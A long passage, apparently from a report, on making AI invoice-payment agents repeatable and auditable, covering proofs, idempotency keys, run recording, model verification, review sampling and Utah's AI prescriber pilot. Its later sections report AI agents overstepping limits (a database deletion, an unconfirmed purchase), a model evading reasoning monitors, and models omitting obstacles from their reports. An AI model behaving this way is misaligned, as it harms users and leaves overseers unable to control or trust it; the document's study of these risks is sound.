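The program receives only an account number, a currency and a total, which a model usually has to find on the invoice. If the model reads €4,800 as €4,300, the program will pay €4,300. Anvari's tests on receipts showed that small models often miscopy such values, even from clean text.

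Some documents also don't fit the fields. One invoice may cover two orders, another may subtract a credit for damaged goods, and a third may have a handwritten note about a price the buyer agreed by telephone. A program can handle the cases someone anticipated, but there will always be others. The program should probably decide when every field is present and the numbers add up, and pass everything else to a person or to a model that can only recommend an action.

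How much moving decisions into program code improves repeatability depends on the mix of documents. If 95% of a company's invoices follow the standard pattern, the program can decide those the same way every time, and variation in the model's judgement affects only the remaining 5%. A company that mostly receives unusual contracts would gain much less.

### What a machine-checked proof adds

A proof can cover every possible invoice, including those that nobody thought to test. For the version that counts delivery, the company might want to prove that

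$$\text{decide}(i, o) = \text{pay} \;\Rightarrow\; 100 \times \text{total}(i) \le 105 \times \text{total}(o)$$

for every invoice *i* and order *o*. The argument is short. The program returns "pay" in only one place, and it gets there only if the inequality is true. Proofs about larger programs can be enormous, so people use a proof checker, as Qin and colleagues did for Vosti. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes proof a good task for language models, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. It doesn't matter how often the model goes wrong along the way.

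Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest demonstration so far. Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned these tests into precise mathematical statements about all inputs and wrote proofs of them, and a separate checker called Rocq verified the proofs. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

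The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test program calls a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that the programs exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, on inputs smaller than 64 MB. РБК-Украина's Ukrainian news report *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") lists some of the bugs Claude found in the process. One bug, in an image decoder, appears only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, a combination that ordinary testing could miss for years.

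A program that is guaranteed not to crash can still make wrong payments, such as paying every invoice twice. To prove that a program follows the payment policy, somebody has to write the policy as a formal specification. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, also describes this step as necessary before any AI system can verify a program. Whoever writes the specification has to decide whether delivery counts, just as the programmer did. If the same model writes both the program and the specification, both may contain the same misreading of the policy.

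Category's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof that is closer to accounting. The company, which builds software for processing digital transactions, proved in Rocq that every transaction its system design accepts will be able to pay at least its processing fees. Its staff wrote the proof by hand in July 2025, which took four person-weeks. Category now thinks AI agents might do more than 95% of the work. A rule about a 5% tolerance is far simpler, so the effort of proving it is unlikely to be the main obstacle for an invoice program.

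Even a correct proof leaves gaps. The consultancy Thoughtworks warns that a program can meet its specification and still do harm if the specification leaves out an important requirement. For example, each of the two €4,600 invoices satisfies the inequality above, but the company still pays more than twice the value of its order. Faults can also lie in software that the proof doesn't cover. In *who watches the watchers*, kirancodes tested a verified version of the compression program zlib and found a memory error in the underlying software, which runs programs written in the proof language Lean. Anthropic's proofs likewise assume a simplified model of the Linux operating system and apply only to programs that do one thing at a time on one type of processor. For the invoice program, the most important gap is that the proof doesn't cover whether the model reads the total correctly from the page.

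### Stored decisions

A company can also save a model's first answer and reuse it, which makes decisions repeatable even if the model isn't. When a document arrives, the harness computes a key for it, such as a SHA-256 hash, and looks it up in a table of earlier decisions. If the key is there, the harness returns the saved decision without running the model. Otherwise it runs the model and saves the result. Similarly, when R-LAM repeats an analysis, it reuses the recorded output of each earlier step instead of running the step again.

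The key has to cover everything that the decision depended on. If it covers only the invoice, the harness will go on returning "hold" after the buyer has amended the order to include delivery. A better key combines the invoice, the order, the supplier's record and the version of the payment policy:

$$k = \text{SHA-256}(\text{invoice}, \text{order}, \text{supplier}, \text{policy version})$$

Changing any of these produces a new key and therefore a new decision. An amended order needs a new decision, but a second scan of the same page does not, and one stray character in the scanned text is enough to change the hash. If the harness computes the key from the extracted fields instead of the raw text, two scans will share a decision as long as the model reads the same values from both.

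If two copies arrive at the same moment, the harness may search for both before it has saved a result for either. The model will then run twice and may reach different decisions. The harness can prevent this by reserving the key before it starts the model and making the second copy wait.

Storing a decision preserves whatever the model chose the first time. Suppose it would pay the €4,800 invoice in 90% of runs and hold it in the rest. One time in ten, the first answer will be "hold", and the company will get that answer for every later copy. The model decides separately on an almost identical invoice from another supplier, and may pay it. The method therefore gives consistent answers about one document but can still treat similar documents differently, and it doesn't help predict the decision on a new one.

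### Preventing a second payment

Returning the same decision twice is harmless unless the harness also carries it out twice. Suppose the agent sends a payment of €4,510, the bank makes the transfer, and the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. The harness can't tell whether the payment went through. If it tries again, the supplier may receive €9,020, but if it doesn't, the supplier may receive nothing. A harness that automatically retries failed steps, as Dhage's does, will eventually run into this problem if one of its tools makes payments.

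The usual solution is an idempotency key. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting an invoice's status to "paid" is idempotent, while transferring €4,510 is not. To make the transfer behave as if it were, the harness attaches a unique key to the request:

1. The harness creates the key and saves it before it contacts the bank.
2. The bank's software records the key together with the payment, in a single step that either succeeds or fails as a whole.
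3. If the confirmation doesn't arrive, the harness sends the request again with the same key.
4. The bank's software finds the key, makes no new transfer and returns the result of the first one.

This works only if the payment service supports such keys and keeps them for longer than the harness might go on retrying.

With an AI agent, the main risk is that a retry gets a new key. If the harness restarts the whole run after a failure, the model may describe the same payment differently. In the earlier example, one run wrote "Invoice 881" in the note and another wrote "Payment for invoice 881". A key made from the full text of the request would differ between these runs, and the bank would pay both requests. Ordinary code should therefore generate the key using only what identifies the debt, such as the supplier's number in the company's records and the invoice number. If the company pays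 an invoice in instalments, the key also needs to include the instalment number.

The key should not include the amount. Suppose the first attempt pays €4,510 and the repeated run requests €5,410. If the key included the amount, the second request would look like a new payment. Without the amount, the two keys match, so the payment service can detect the different amounts, refuse the second request and report the conflict.

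Thoughtworks says formal verification can prove, for example, that a transaction never processes twice. Here the proof would have to cover the harness and the payment service, including a failure at any point between them. It wouldn't have to cover the model, because the key is the same however many times the model issues the payment request.

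## Recording runs and replaying them

An idempotency key stops the agent from paying an invoice twice, but the company also needs a record, made at the time, to explain why the agent paid it at all. If an auditor asks about the €4,800 payment a year later, the provider may have retired the model, and a buyer may have amended the purchase order. Running the agent again would then show what a different system does with different data.

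### What a record has to hold

*AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restarts agents partway through a task. The system writes one record for each model call and tool call. For a model call, it stores the messages, settings, tool descriptions and the provider's response. For a tool call, it stores the tool's name, arguments, returned value and any error. Records for an invoice agent need most of these fields and a few others.

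| What the company records | What it can't establish otherwise |
|---|---|
| The invoice as it arrived | Whether the supplier wrote €4,800 or the scanning software misread the page |
| Model version | Whether a new model explains a change in decisions |
| Instructions and tool descriptions | Whether the agent had a rule on delivery charges at the time |
| Settings in the request as sent | Whether random sampling was on |
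| Tool names and arguments | Which order the agent looked up and which account it paid |
| Tool results | The total on the purchase order that day |
| Errors and retries | Whether an earlier attempt failed, and at which step |
| The model's raw answer and the decision that software extracted from it | Whether the model chose "hold" or the software filled it in |

Some recorders save space by storing only a hash of each tool result. Suppose the company hashes the current purchase order and the result doesn't match the recorded hash. Somebody has changed the order, but the company can't tell from the hash whether the old total was €4,500 or €4,600. At €4,600 the ceiling would have been €4,830, and the payment would have been within policy on either reading.

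One of the banking tests in *DFAH-Bench* shows why the last row of the table matters. Khatchadourian used a model to judge whether an agent's proposed action was allowed. Three times the model made a clear choice, but the probabilities it gave for the options added up to 0.99 instead of 1, so the software rejected its answers and marked the actions for review. Without the raw answers, anyone reading the log would think the model had been unable to decide.

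A complete record shows what information the model had and what the agent did with it, but it doesn't fully explain why the model chose as it did. Any reasoning the model wrote is also output, and may not describe the computation that produced the decision.

### Three runs and one escalation

Khatchadourian's case DQ-001, the invented data record with a negative trade price, shows what a record can settle. Claude Sonnet 4 ran three times, with these results:

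| Run | Tools in order | Recorded decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | error details, past fixes, past fixes, reference data, escalate to a person | quarantine |
| 2 | error details, reference data, past fixes, past fixes, past fixes | quarantine |
| 3 | error details, reference data, past fixes, past fixes, past fixes | quarantine |

Rerunning a case gives evidence of what the agent tends to do, but it is a poor substitute for a record of what the agent did in a particular run. The record of run 1, for example, shows that the agent tried to alert a person. A rerun could easily suggest that it didn't, since the agent never called the escalation tool in two of the three runs.

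But this record doesn't include the arguments or results, so nobody can tell from it what the agent wrote in the escalation or whether the call succeeded.

Khatchadourian also reports three faults in how the study recorded its runs. In one, described earlier, the software filled in default decisions without marking them. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the later study's measure of agreement was five percentage points higher for decisions than for tool sequences. As few as 16 defaults among the 300 decisions could account for that gap.

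Another fault was that the logs for the Claude models list a temperature of zero, although the software never sent a temperature setting to Anthropic. A recorder should therefore copy the settings from the outgoing request, not from the company's configuration file.

The third fault destroyed data. When a model's decisions differed between runs, the software rewrote the logs for that case and left empty lists where the tool results belonged. Data was therefore lost mainly in the cases an investigator would most want to compare. A recorder that can add entries but not change them would avoid this.

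### What goes missing from records

The later *DFAH-Bench* experiments stored arguments and results, and treated an unreadable decision as missing instead of supplying a default. They also included the deletion test described earlier. Only a comparison with a separate log of completed calls detected every missing call in that test. A check of the records' format detected none, because an empty list of calls is valid.

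Both logs came from the same program, so a call that neither captured would still go unnoticed. For payments, a company's bank statement is a more independent source.

Missing data may also be concentrated in certain kinds of task. Khatchadourian scheduled 1,080 banking runs, and every one left a record of how it ended, but 47 of the records didn't show whether the agent had completed the task. In one group, 18 of the 21 unknown outcomes were unknown because the agent's request to the model exceeded a limit of 500,000 bytes. A company that analysed only its complete records could similarly overlook its longest contracts.

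### Three activities called replay

The word "replay" can mislead because people use it to mean reading back a stored record, rerunning the agent with frozen tool results, or rerunning it against live systems. NovaFabric (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), an open-source recorder for agents, has five replay modes, three of which run nothing. One of those three, "exact" mode, only reports whether the record includes a fixed software environment and a seed for every model call.

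Of the three, only reading back the record answers the auditor's question about a past payment. It works even if the model no longer exists.

A rerun with frozen results gives the agent the replies that its tools returned the first time. If the model runs again, the company can check whether the model would make the same decision from the same information. Some systems also freeze the model's responses, so the rerun tests only the ordinary software around the model. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, replayed each of six recorded failures 20 times this way and got identical runs every time. Simple programs stood in for the models even in the original runs, which makes the result less impressive than it sounds.

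A live rerun shows what the agent would do today. The agent might hold the €4,800 invoice only because the company has already paid it, or it might pay the invoice again. NovaFabric sorts tools by whether they change anything and blocks live calls to those that do unless the operator has explicitly allowed them.

### When the agent asks a new question

Recorded results cover only the requests the agent made in the original run. If the agent searched the company's email for the order number in that run but searches for the supplier's name in the rerun, the recording has no result to return.

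The harness could return an empty result, but the model would then proceed as if no such message existed. It could run the search live, but the mailbox may have changed since. Or it could stop and report that the runs have diverged, which seems the safest default. Khatchadourian leaves the choice open but says that an experiment needs an explicit rule for such calls.

NovaFabric stops by default if a call has no recorded reply or a recorded reply goes unused. Chronicle matches replies by the tool's name and position, so the third call to a tool gets the third recorded reply. It stops if the agent calls a tool more or fewer times than in the recorded run. But if the agent looks up the same two suppliers in the opposite order, the number of calls still matches, so Chronicle continues and each lookup returns the other supplier's record.

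New questions are likely to be common. In *DFAH-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each handled 100 invented cases three times. In about two-thirds of the cases where all three decisions agreed, the tool calls or their arguments still differed. Some of these differences were only in the wording of a message, which a more lenient matching rule could ignore.

### Testing a fix against a past mistake

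Frozen results are more dependable for testing the company's own code. One of the six failures in Chronicle involves an invoice and a payment in the wrong currency. The fix is a currency check in the payment tool. To test it, Chronicle returns the model's original request from the record and runs the new payment tool on it. The test passes if the tool refuses the payment.

For all six failures, the old code failed such tests and the corrected code passed them. Chawla and Koul also made 192 small alterations to the corrected tools, such as changing a comparison. The tests detected 51, including every alteration that let the original unsafe action through. No test built from these recordings could have caught 110 of the others, because the recorded input either never reached the altered code or led to the same decision. A test built from a recorded mistake is therefore a good check on whether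 that mistake can recur, but it covers only one input.

### Storage, privacy and tampering

Recording adds little computing time. For each step, Chronicle added 23 microseconds, while a model call takes seconds, and stored at most 1.44 kilobytes. At ten steps per invoice, a month's records for 10,000 invoices would take up about 144 megabytes.

A real agent could need far more storage, because each request to the model repeats all the earlier text. If a run has 20 model calls and each adds 1,000 tokens, saving every request in full takes 210,000 tokens, while saving only the new text takes 20,000. Scanned pages add to the total.

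Privacy is the harder problem, since the record copies everything the agent reads, including names and bank details. Chronicle removes sensitive values before it stores anything, but a record without the account number can't show who received the money. NovaFabric can store hashes in place of some tool results, but it can't use those results in a rerun. Hashes also protect short values poorly. There are only about a million possible amounts under €10,000, so anyone could hash them all and find the match, unless the recorder adds a secret to the value before hashing it.

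Keeping evidence can also conflict with a person's request to have their data erased. In NovaFabric, a legal hold, which preserves records for a dispute, applies to the whole store, so a dispute over one invoice stops the company from erasing anyone's personal data there. Separate stores for different suppliers or periods would limit how much data a hold covers. How long a company must keep its logs depends partly on the law.

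Someone who wants to hide a mistake might edit the record. NovaFabric can sign each record, obtain a timestamp from an outside service and enter the signature in a log that permits only additions. These measures make later changes detectable, but they don't show that the record was complete. If the recorder missed a payment, the signature will still be valid. Seyedkazemi Ardebili also warns that a signature proves only that somebody had the key, so the company needs separate evidence of whose key it was.

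### Which model produced the output

The model name in a record normally comes from the provider, and the customer has to take it on trust. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a test of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, in which the outputs of 11 were statistically incompatible with the official weights. A provider might substitute a cheaper model or store the weights with fewer digits (quantization) to save money, but a mismatch can also be accidental.

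If a server is deterministic and the customer has an identical one, the customer can repeat the computation and look for any difference. Otherwise, the check has to tolerate rounding. *TOPLOC* (2025) does this by comparing compact fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, which the provider must supply. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, also developed a method that needs only the text and the seed. The checker runs the same model on the provider's text, adds the same random amounts to the logits, and compares its own choice of token, $\hat{t}$, with the provider's, $t^*$:

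$$\delta = (z_{\hat{t}} + T g_{\hat{t}}) - (z_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

Here *z* is a logit from the checker's model, *T* is the temperature and *g* is the random amount. If the checker and the provider chose the same token, the score is zero. If the checker's totals are 10.1 for "hold" and 10.0 for "pay", and the provider returned "pay", the score is 0.1, which rounding might explain. A score of 3 would be much more suspicious.

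With the right model and seed, more than 98% of tokens matched. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the method almost perfectly detected weights reduced to 4 bits within 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as storing the attention keys and values in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When honest servers used several types of GPU, the basic score couldn't reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 on one model.

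A payment request may be only 30 tokens long, so the checker would have to pool many invoices. The result would be evidence about the provider's service in general, not about who or what decided on a particular invoice. The method also requires the model's weights, which rules out closed models such as Claude and GPT.

### Checking closed models

Customers can test a closed model without the provider's help by analysing its answers, but ordinary text provides little evidence. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tried to identify which of nine providers had produced text from the same large Llama model. A simple classifier was right 13% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. The paper instead proposes asking the model to generate random output.

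Stronger checks require the provider's cooperation. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the customer repeats parts of the computation inside secure hardware that keeps the weights hidden. Hashes show whether anyone has altered the stored values, and comparing the numbers within a tolerance shows whether the computation was right.

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes random audits. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model, which fixes the weights without revealing them, and logs about a kilobyte per token. An auditor sends requests that look like any customer's and asks for proof only after receiving the answers. The table gives the share of dishonest answers that the method detected.

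| What the provider did | Detected per request |
|---|---|
| Used a smaller model | 42–99% |
| Used 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit | 1.3–10.3% |

Even a low detection rate is enough to catch a provider that cheats often. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and audits detect 1% of the cheating they check, 3,000 audits have a 95% chance of catching it. Guo and colleagues estimated a false-positive rate below 1 in 100,000, but they extrapolated this from a few thousand requests with no false alarms. Logging slowed the servers by 1% or less. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer, which is practical only because audits are rare.

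A company that wants proof for one payment could in principle use the system in *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026). It produces a proof for an individual response without revealing the model's weights, and anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer in about 10 milliseconds. In calibration tests, it rejected none of about 3.8 million pieces of computation that had been run as claimed. But one proof took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

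By default, the proof also tolerates errors in just under half of the computation and just under half of the generated tokens. Lowering both limits to 10% would make it about 6.6 times as expensive. Song designed these limits to catch providers that save money by running a cheaper model, and explicitly does not aim to catch small changes to the output. Changing "hold" to "pay" may take a single token, so a response could pass the check with its decision reversed.

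## Checking actions before and after they take effect

A record can show a year later why the agent paid €4,800, but it can't recover the money. To prevent a wrong payment, the company has to check the model's request before it reaches the bank. Reviewing payments afterwards is usually cheaper but often too late to stop them.

Two mistakes show how the checks differ. In one, the agent occasionally swaps two digits and asks to pay €5,410 for the €4,510 invoice. In the other, the agent never counts delivery towards the ceiling, although the finance director has ruled that it should, so it asks to pay the €4,800 invoice.

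| Check | Swapped digits (€5,410) | Ignored delivery charge (€4,800) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Stop the payment | Stop it if the rules count delivery |
| Preview in a copy of the accounts | Shows a €900 overpayment | Shows €300 more than the order |
| Human approval | Depends on the clerk's attention | Depends on whether the clerk knows the ruling |
| Three runs compared | Usually expose the mistake | Never expose it |
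| Random 5% review afterwards | 5% chance of finding it | 5% chance for each invoice, but the mistake repeats |

### Fixed rules on a proposed payment

The harness can test every payment request against a few rules before it sends anything to the bank:

- The bank account matches the supplier's record.
- The amount equals the invoice total.
- All payments against the order, including this one, come to at most 105% of the order.
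- The company hasn't already paid this invoice number.

A request for €5,410 breaks the second and third rules. A request for €4,800 breaks the third, because the ceiling is €4,725. The model's reasoning doesn't affect either result.

A ceiling alone would miss some errors. If the agent turned €4,510 into €4,150, the supplier would get €360 too little, but the payment would still be under the ceiling. The second rule catches this only if the harness has the right invoice total. If the total was misread, the request and the invoice record can contain the same wrong figure, and the request can pass all four rules.

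Payment rules also can't catch a payment that the agent never requests. If the agent wrongly holds the €4,510 invoice, the company may not find out until the supplier sends a reminder. To catch such mistakes earlier, the company can add a rule that sends a clerk any held invoice that would have passed all the payment rules.

These rules have to be in the harness, not just in the model's instructions. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Code can block an action that an instruction would only make less likely, but only if the agent has no other way to reach the bank. An agent that can run its own programs therefore shouldn't have access to the bank password.

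### A preview in a copy of the accounts

To preview a request, the harness carries it out on a copy of the accounts and lists what changed. For the €4,800 payment, the list would show the invoice as paid, €4,800 less in the bank and an order overspent by €300.

Previews are most useful when a request looks harmless but has wide effects. A request to update the bank details of every supplier called "Halden" might change one record or forty, and the wording doesn't show which. But a rule or a person still has to decide whether the listed changes are acceptable. A preview also doesn't cover anything outside the copy, such as whether the bank account belongs to a fraudster.

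The harness should then send exactly the request it previewed. If it runs the agent again instead, the second run may produce a different request. An agent that swaps the digits in one run out of five could produce a correct preview and then overpay 20% of the time.

The accounts may also change between the preview and the payment. Suppose the preview at 10:00 shows an unpaid invoice, a colleague pays it by hand at 10:01, and the harness pays it again at 10:02. To prevent this, the harness can save the version number of each record used in the preview and block the payment if any of those numbers has changed.

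### How well people catch rare errors

*Key Findings*, from the Princeton team behind the reliability tracker, suggests that moderate reliability may be enough when people review an agent's output, but describes unpredictable failure 10% of the time as unacceptable for an unsupervised agent. The first claim assumes that reviewers notice most of the failures, which gets harder as the agent improves and failures become rarer.

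Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. If an AI agent got 100 of 10,000 invoices wrong, and a clerk who had to approve every invoice missed 30% of the errors, 30 wrong payments would go through.

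The 30% is only a rough guide for invoices, since a clerk can compare the figures one by one, which isn't much like searching a picture. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, also found that people missed far fewer rare items when they could correct their last answer. Many of the misses seem to come from answering too quickly. A company could therefore wait an hour before sending an approved payment, so that the clerk can still withdraw it.

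Approving everything also takes a lot of time. At two minutes each, 10,000 invoices a month take 333 hours, or about two full-time jobs. Suppose the fixed rules flag 400 invoices, including 80 of the 100 wrong ones. Reviewing those takes the clerk 13 hours, and because one in five contains an error, the clerk has good reason to stay alert. The other 20 errors go through unseen. If the clerk also had to approve the remaining 9,600 invoices, only one in 480 would be wrong, and the clerk would probably miss many of those errors.

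A company can estimate what share of errors its clerks catch by adding fake requests with known errors, which the harness never sends to the bank. If a clerk catches 35 out of 50 fakes, the detection rate is about 70%. If the same clerk found 70 errors in real requests that month, those requests probably contained about 100. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, because a clerk who spots every swapped digit may still miss errors involving delivery charges.

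The screen should show the clerk the invoice and the order themselves, because a busy clerk may approve a payment on the strength of a mistaken summary. The agent might write "goods value €4,700, 4.4% over the order, within policy", where the figures are right but the payment is not within policy. For large payments, the clerk could decide on an amount before seeing the agent's. The approval should apply only to the account, amount and date the clerk saw, so that any later change needs a new approval.

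### Comparing several runs

The harness can run the agent three times on the same invoice without letting any run pay, and then compare the accounts, amounts and dates that the runs request. If each run errs independently 10% of the time, the majority is wrong with probability

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

This reduces the wrong decisions on 10,000 invoices from 1,000 to 280. The 280 figure is a worst case because it assumes that wrong runs all make the same mistake. If two runs swapped different digits, they would request different amounts, and neither amount would have a majority.

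Sending every disagreement to a clerk is safer than taking a vote. All three runs make the same mistake at most 0.1% of the time, so no more than about 10 wrong decisions get through. If each invoice has only one possible mistake, the runs disagree with probability

$$3 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.27$$

and the clerk receives 2,700 invoices. This is too many for most companies, but the number falls quickly as the agent improves. At an error rate of 1%, about 300 of the 10,000 invoices go to the clerk, and the chance that even one wrong decision gets through is about 1%.

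These figures hold only if the errors are independent, but many agents probably also make systematic mistakes, which every run repeats. Suppose an agent gets the same 8% of invoices wrong in every run, and random errors on the rest bring its overall error rate to 10%. A vote among three runs lowers the rate only to 8.1%. If the clerk checks every invoice on which the runs disagree, that is about 590 out of 10,000, but it includes none of the 800 that the agent always gets wrong.

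Rerunning the agent is also an unreliable way to find gaps in the policy. Before the finance director's ruling, the agent paid the €4,800 invoice in 90% of runs. At that rate, there was a 35% chance that it would have paid the invoice in all of ten runs, and nobody would have learned that the policy was unclear.

How well repeating a question exposes errors depends on whether the model makes the same errors each time. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. Its success rate on single attempts could therefore be anywhere from 62.5% to about 91%. The lower rate would mean that the model always fails on the same questions, so repeating them would be useless. If every question instead had the same 9% risk of failure on each attempt, the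 rate would be about 91%, and disagreement between attempts would reveal nearly all the errors.

Using a different model for one of the runs should make shared mistakes less common, but two models may well misread a vague policy in the same way.

### Reviewing a sample afterwards

If a clerk reviews a random 5% of payments, the sample contains on average 5% of the wrong ones. With 20 wrong payments among 10,000, the clerk reviews 500 payments and can expect to come across one of the 20. There is a 36% chance that the sample contains none of them:

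$$0.95^{20} = 0.36$$

A single disastrous payment has a 95% chance of going unreviewed, and if the clerk finds it, the money has usually gone. The company can probably deduct a €900 overpayment from the supplier's next invoice, but it may never recover a payment to a fraudster.

Sampling is much better at estimating how often the agent goes wrong. If 5 of the 500 payments are wrong, the best estimate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 2.3%. If none are wrong, by the 3/*n* rule the rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or 60 payments a month. These estimates assume that the clerk recognises every error in the sample. A clerk who misses 30% of them would find 5 when there were about 7.

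The precision depends on how many payments the clerk reviews and hardly at all on the percentage. A small firm that reviews 5% of its 200 monthly invoices looks at only ten. If all ten are correct, the error rate could still be as high as 26%.

Sampling also works well against mistakes the agent makes consistently, which comparing repeated runs can't expose. If the agent wrongly pays 50 invoices a month because of delivery charges, a 5% sample has a 92% chance of including at least one of them. The company can then search its records for the others and correct the rule. It could still use repeated runs to catch random slips.

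The sample can include a larger share of the large payments. For example, a company could review every payment over €50,000 and a random 5% of the rest. Many invoices allow 30 days for payment, so a company that schedules its payments for the due date can often review the sample while it can still cancel them.

### Utah's staged inspection of an AI prescriber

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne medicine and physicians gradually check less of its work. Patients scan their faces and enter their medical history. The software, from Nolla Health, chooses among eight creams and gels and sends the prescription to a pharmacy (HealthDay, *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State*, 2026).

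*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample. Other accounts differ on the timing, and HealthDay describes the final check as monthly, covering at least 10% of prescriptions.

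Moving to the next stage also requires the AI's prescriptions to match the reviewing physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The AI must never miss a "hard stop", a case that should go straight to a physician because the patient doesn't qualify for the drug. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* lists pregnancy and a weakened immune system among the exclusions.

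A hundred patients can show little more than whether the system is roughly as good as Nolla claims. If physicians agree with 95 out of 100 prescriptions, the long-run agreement rate could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. There is less evidence on hard stops, because only some patients have one. If ten of the first hundred did, a system that misses one hard stop in ten would still catch all ten 35% of the time. Nolla also tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand, its chief medical adviser told KSL in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, but those cases may not resemble the patients who sign up.

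A high agreement rate can also hide a consistent mistake. Suppose a company adopted the 95% test for its invoice agent, and delivery charges put 5% of its invoices over the ceiling. An agent that ignored every delivery charge but made no other mistakes would agree with the clerks about 95% of the time, and would have a 62% chance of passing a test on 100 invoices. Anyone who read the five or so disagreements would notice that they all involved delivery charges, so the company should look at what the disagreements have in common as well as how many there are.

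The American College of Physicians raised a similar objection to an earlier Utah pilot, in which AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. In a letter to the state's medical licensing board, the College argued that agreement rates "standing alone" don't establish that the tool is safe to use independently. It also noted that physician reviewers had rejected, or asked for more information about, some renewals the AI had approved, which suggests that they weren't simply approving whatever they saw.

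In that pilot, Utah asks Doctronic to grade each disagreement by medical risk as well as report the rate. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the cases reported after about three months ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". At that point, a clinician still had to authorise every request. Disagreements over invoices could similarly be graded by the money at stake, so that a reworded note counts less than a wrong account number.

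Because physicians check only a sample of prescriptions in the final stage of the acne pilot, they can miss dangerous ones. If they check 10%, a single dangerous prescription has a 90% chance of going unchecked. Utah can accept this more easily because the usual side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, which patients are likely to notice. Patients can message a physician at any time, and Nolla must report adverse events within 24 hours. An accounts department has less protection, because suppliers complain about underpayments but may not report overpayments.

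A company could copy the stages but would probably need different numbers. At 10,000 invoices a month, the agent would handle its first 500 in little more than a day. Those invoices might all come before the month-end rush and include none from suppliers that send invoices once a quarter. It would be better to end a stage only after clerks have checked a minimum number of each difficult type, such as invoices with delivery charges, credits or foreign currencies.

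The company also needs a rule for when to return to an earlier stage. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) requires Nolla to follow the methods and safety protocols in its proposal, and all parties must sign any amendment. Similarly, a company that changes its agent's model or scanning software should go back to checking every payment in advance, because the earlier results came from a different system.

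### The agent's stated confidence

An agent can rate its confidence in each decision, and the harness can send the low-confidence ones to a person. The local radio station KDXU reports in *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* that Nolla's system similarly refers patients to a physician when it isn't confident enough to recommend a treatment.

Reviewing the decisions with the lowest confidence ratings helps more when wrong decisions reliably get lower ratings than right ones. In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, the success had the higher rating in 54% to 75% of pairs of one success and one failure. If the ratings of successes and failures follow bell curves of the same width and failures are rare, reviewing the least confident 10% of invoices would catch between 13% and 37% of the errors, compared with 10% for a random sample of the same size. At the upper end, confidence is useful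 for choosing which invoices to review, but most of the errors would still be in invoices that nobody checks.

An agent's confidence is probably least useful for catching systematic mistakes. An agent that wrongly leaves delivery out of the total has no reason to report low confidence, since €4,700 is within the ceiling.

### Its written reasoning

Written reasoning can expose that mistake in a single run. If the agent writes "goods value €4,700, so within the 5% tolerance", a clerk who knows the ruling can see what went wrong. A second model could check every run for such sentences, but it may make the same mistake unless its instructions state the ruling.

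Monitoring a model's reasoning works only if the text reflects what determined the action. OpenAI found that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The blogger thezvi quotes this finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and expects such monitoring to soon have little value where it matters most. He accepts that monitors can still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape if they see the model's actions as well as its reasoning.

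The tests concern a model that avoids detection, not one that misreads a payment rule by mistake. An agent that misunderstands the delivery policy has no obvious reason to hide it, so its reasoning may still be useful to an accounts department. But reasoning that looks correct is weak evidence that the payment is correct, so the harness should still check the amount.

### Its own account of what it did

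An agent's final report is less dependable than the record of its tool calls. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the problem under the heading "blocker deception".

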